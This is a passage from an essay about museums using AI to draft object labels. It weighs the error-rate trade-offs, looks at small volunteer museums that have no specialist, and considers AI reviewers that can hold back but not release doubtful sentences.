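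Publishing only 80 labels gives by far the lowest error rate, but it leaves 120 objects a month without one. Compared with checking the 80 riskiest and publishing everything, it avoids seven wrong labels and gives up 113 right ones. It makes sense only if one wrong label does more harm than about 16 right ones do good. The department head is a suitable person to judge that, since it requires no knowledge of miniatures. The museum could also print just the database entry for the unchecked objects, such as "Portrait miniature, Harle, Bristol", which is dull but gives visitors true information.

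### Where there is no expert

A village museum run by volunteers may have nobody who knows about miniatures, so a right to block would be worth little there. Strict rules could even do harm, because museums that had to wait for a specialist might never describe their collections. These museums have the most to gain from AI drafts, since they could never afford to have the texts written.

Small museums could borrow an expert for the few labels that need one. Ten labels a month at 15 minutes each would take a curator at a larger museum two and a half hours. Small museums could also use an AI reviewer, and some evidence suggests it would be a good one. In a study described in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with AI reviews of the same papers. Three former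 journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, considers the study interesting but thinks it doesn't support its headline claims. The study also measured which reviews editors preferred, and editors may prefer a review that misses an error.

A current model may well be better at checking published facts than any expert a village museum could find, but it can't read a paper file that nobody has scanned. A sensible rule might let the AI reviewer hold back a sentence until a person has looked into it, but not release one, as a curator could. The museum would waste some time on false alarms, though less if a volunteer typed the conservator's note about the signature into the database before anyone drafted the label, because both models could then use it to identify which Harle painted the miniature.
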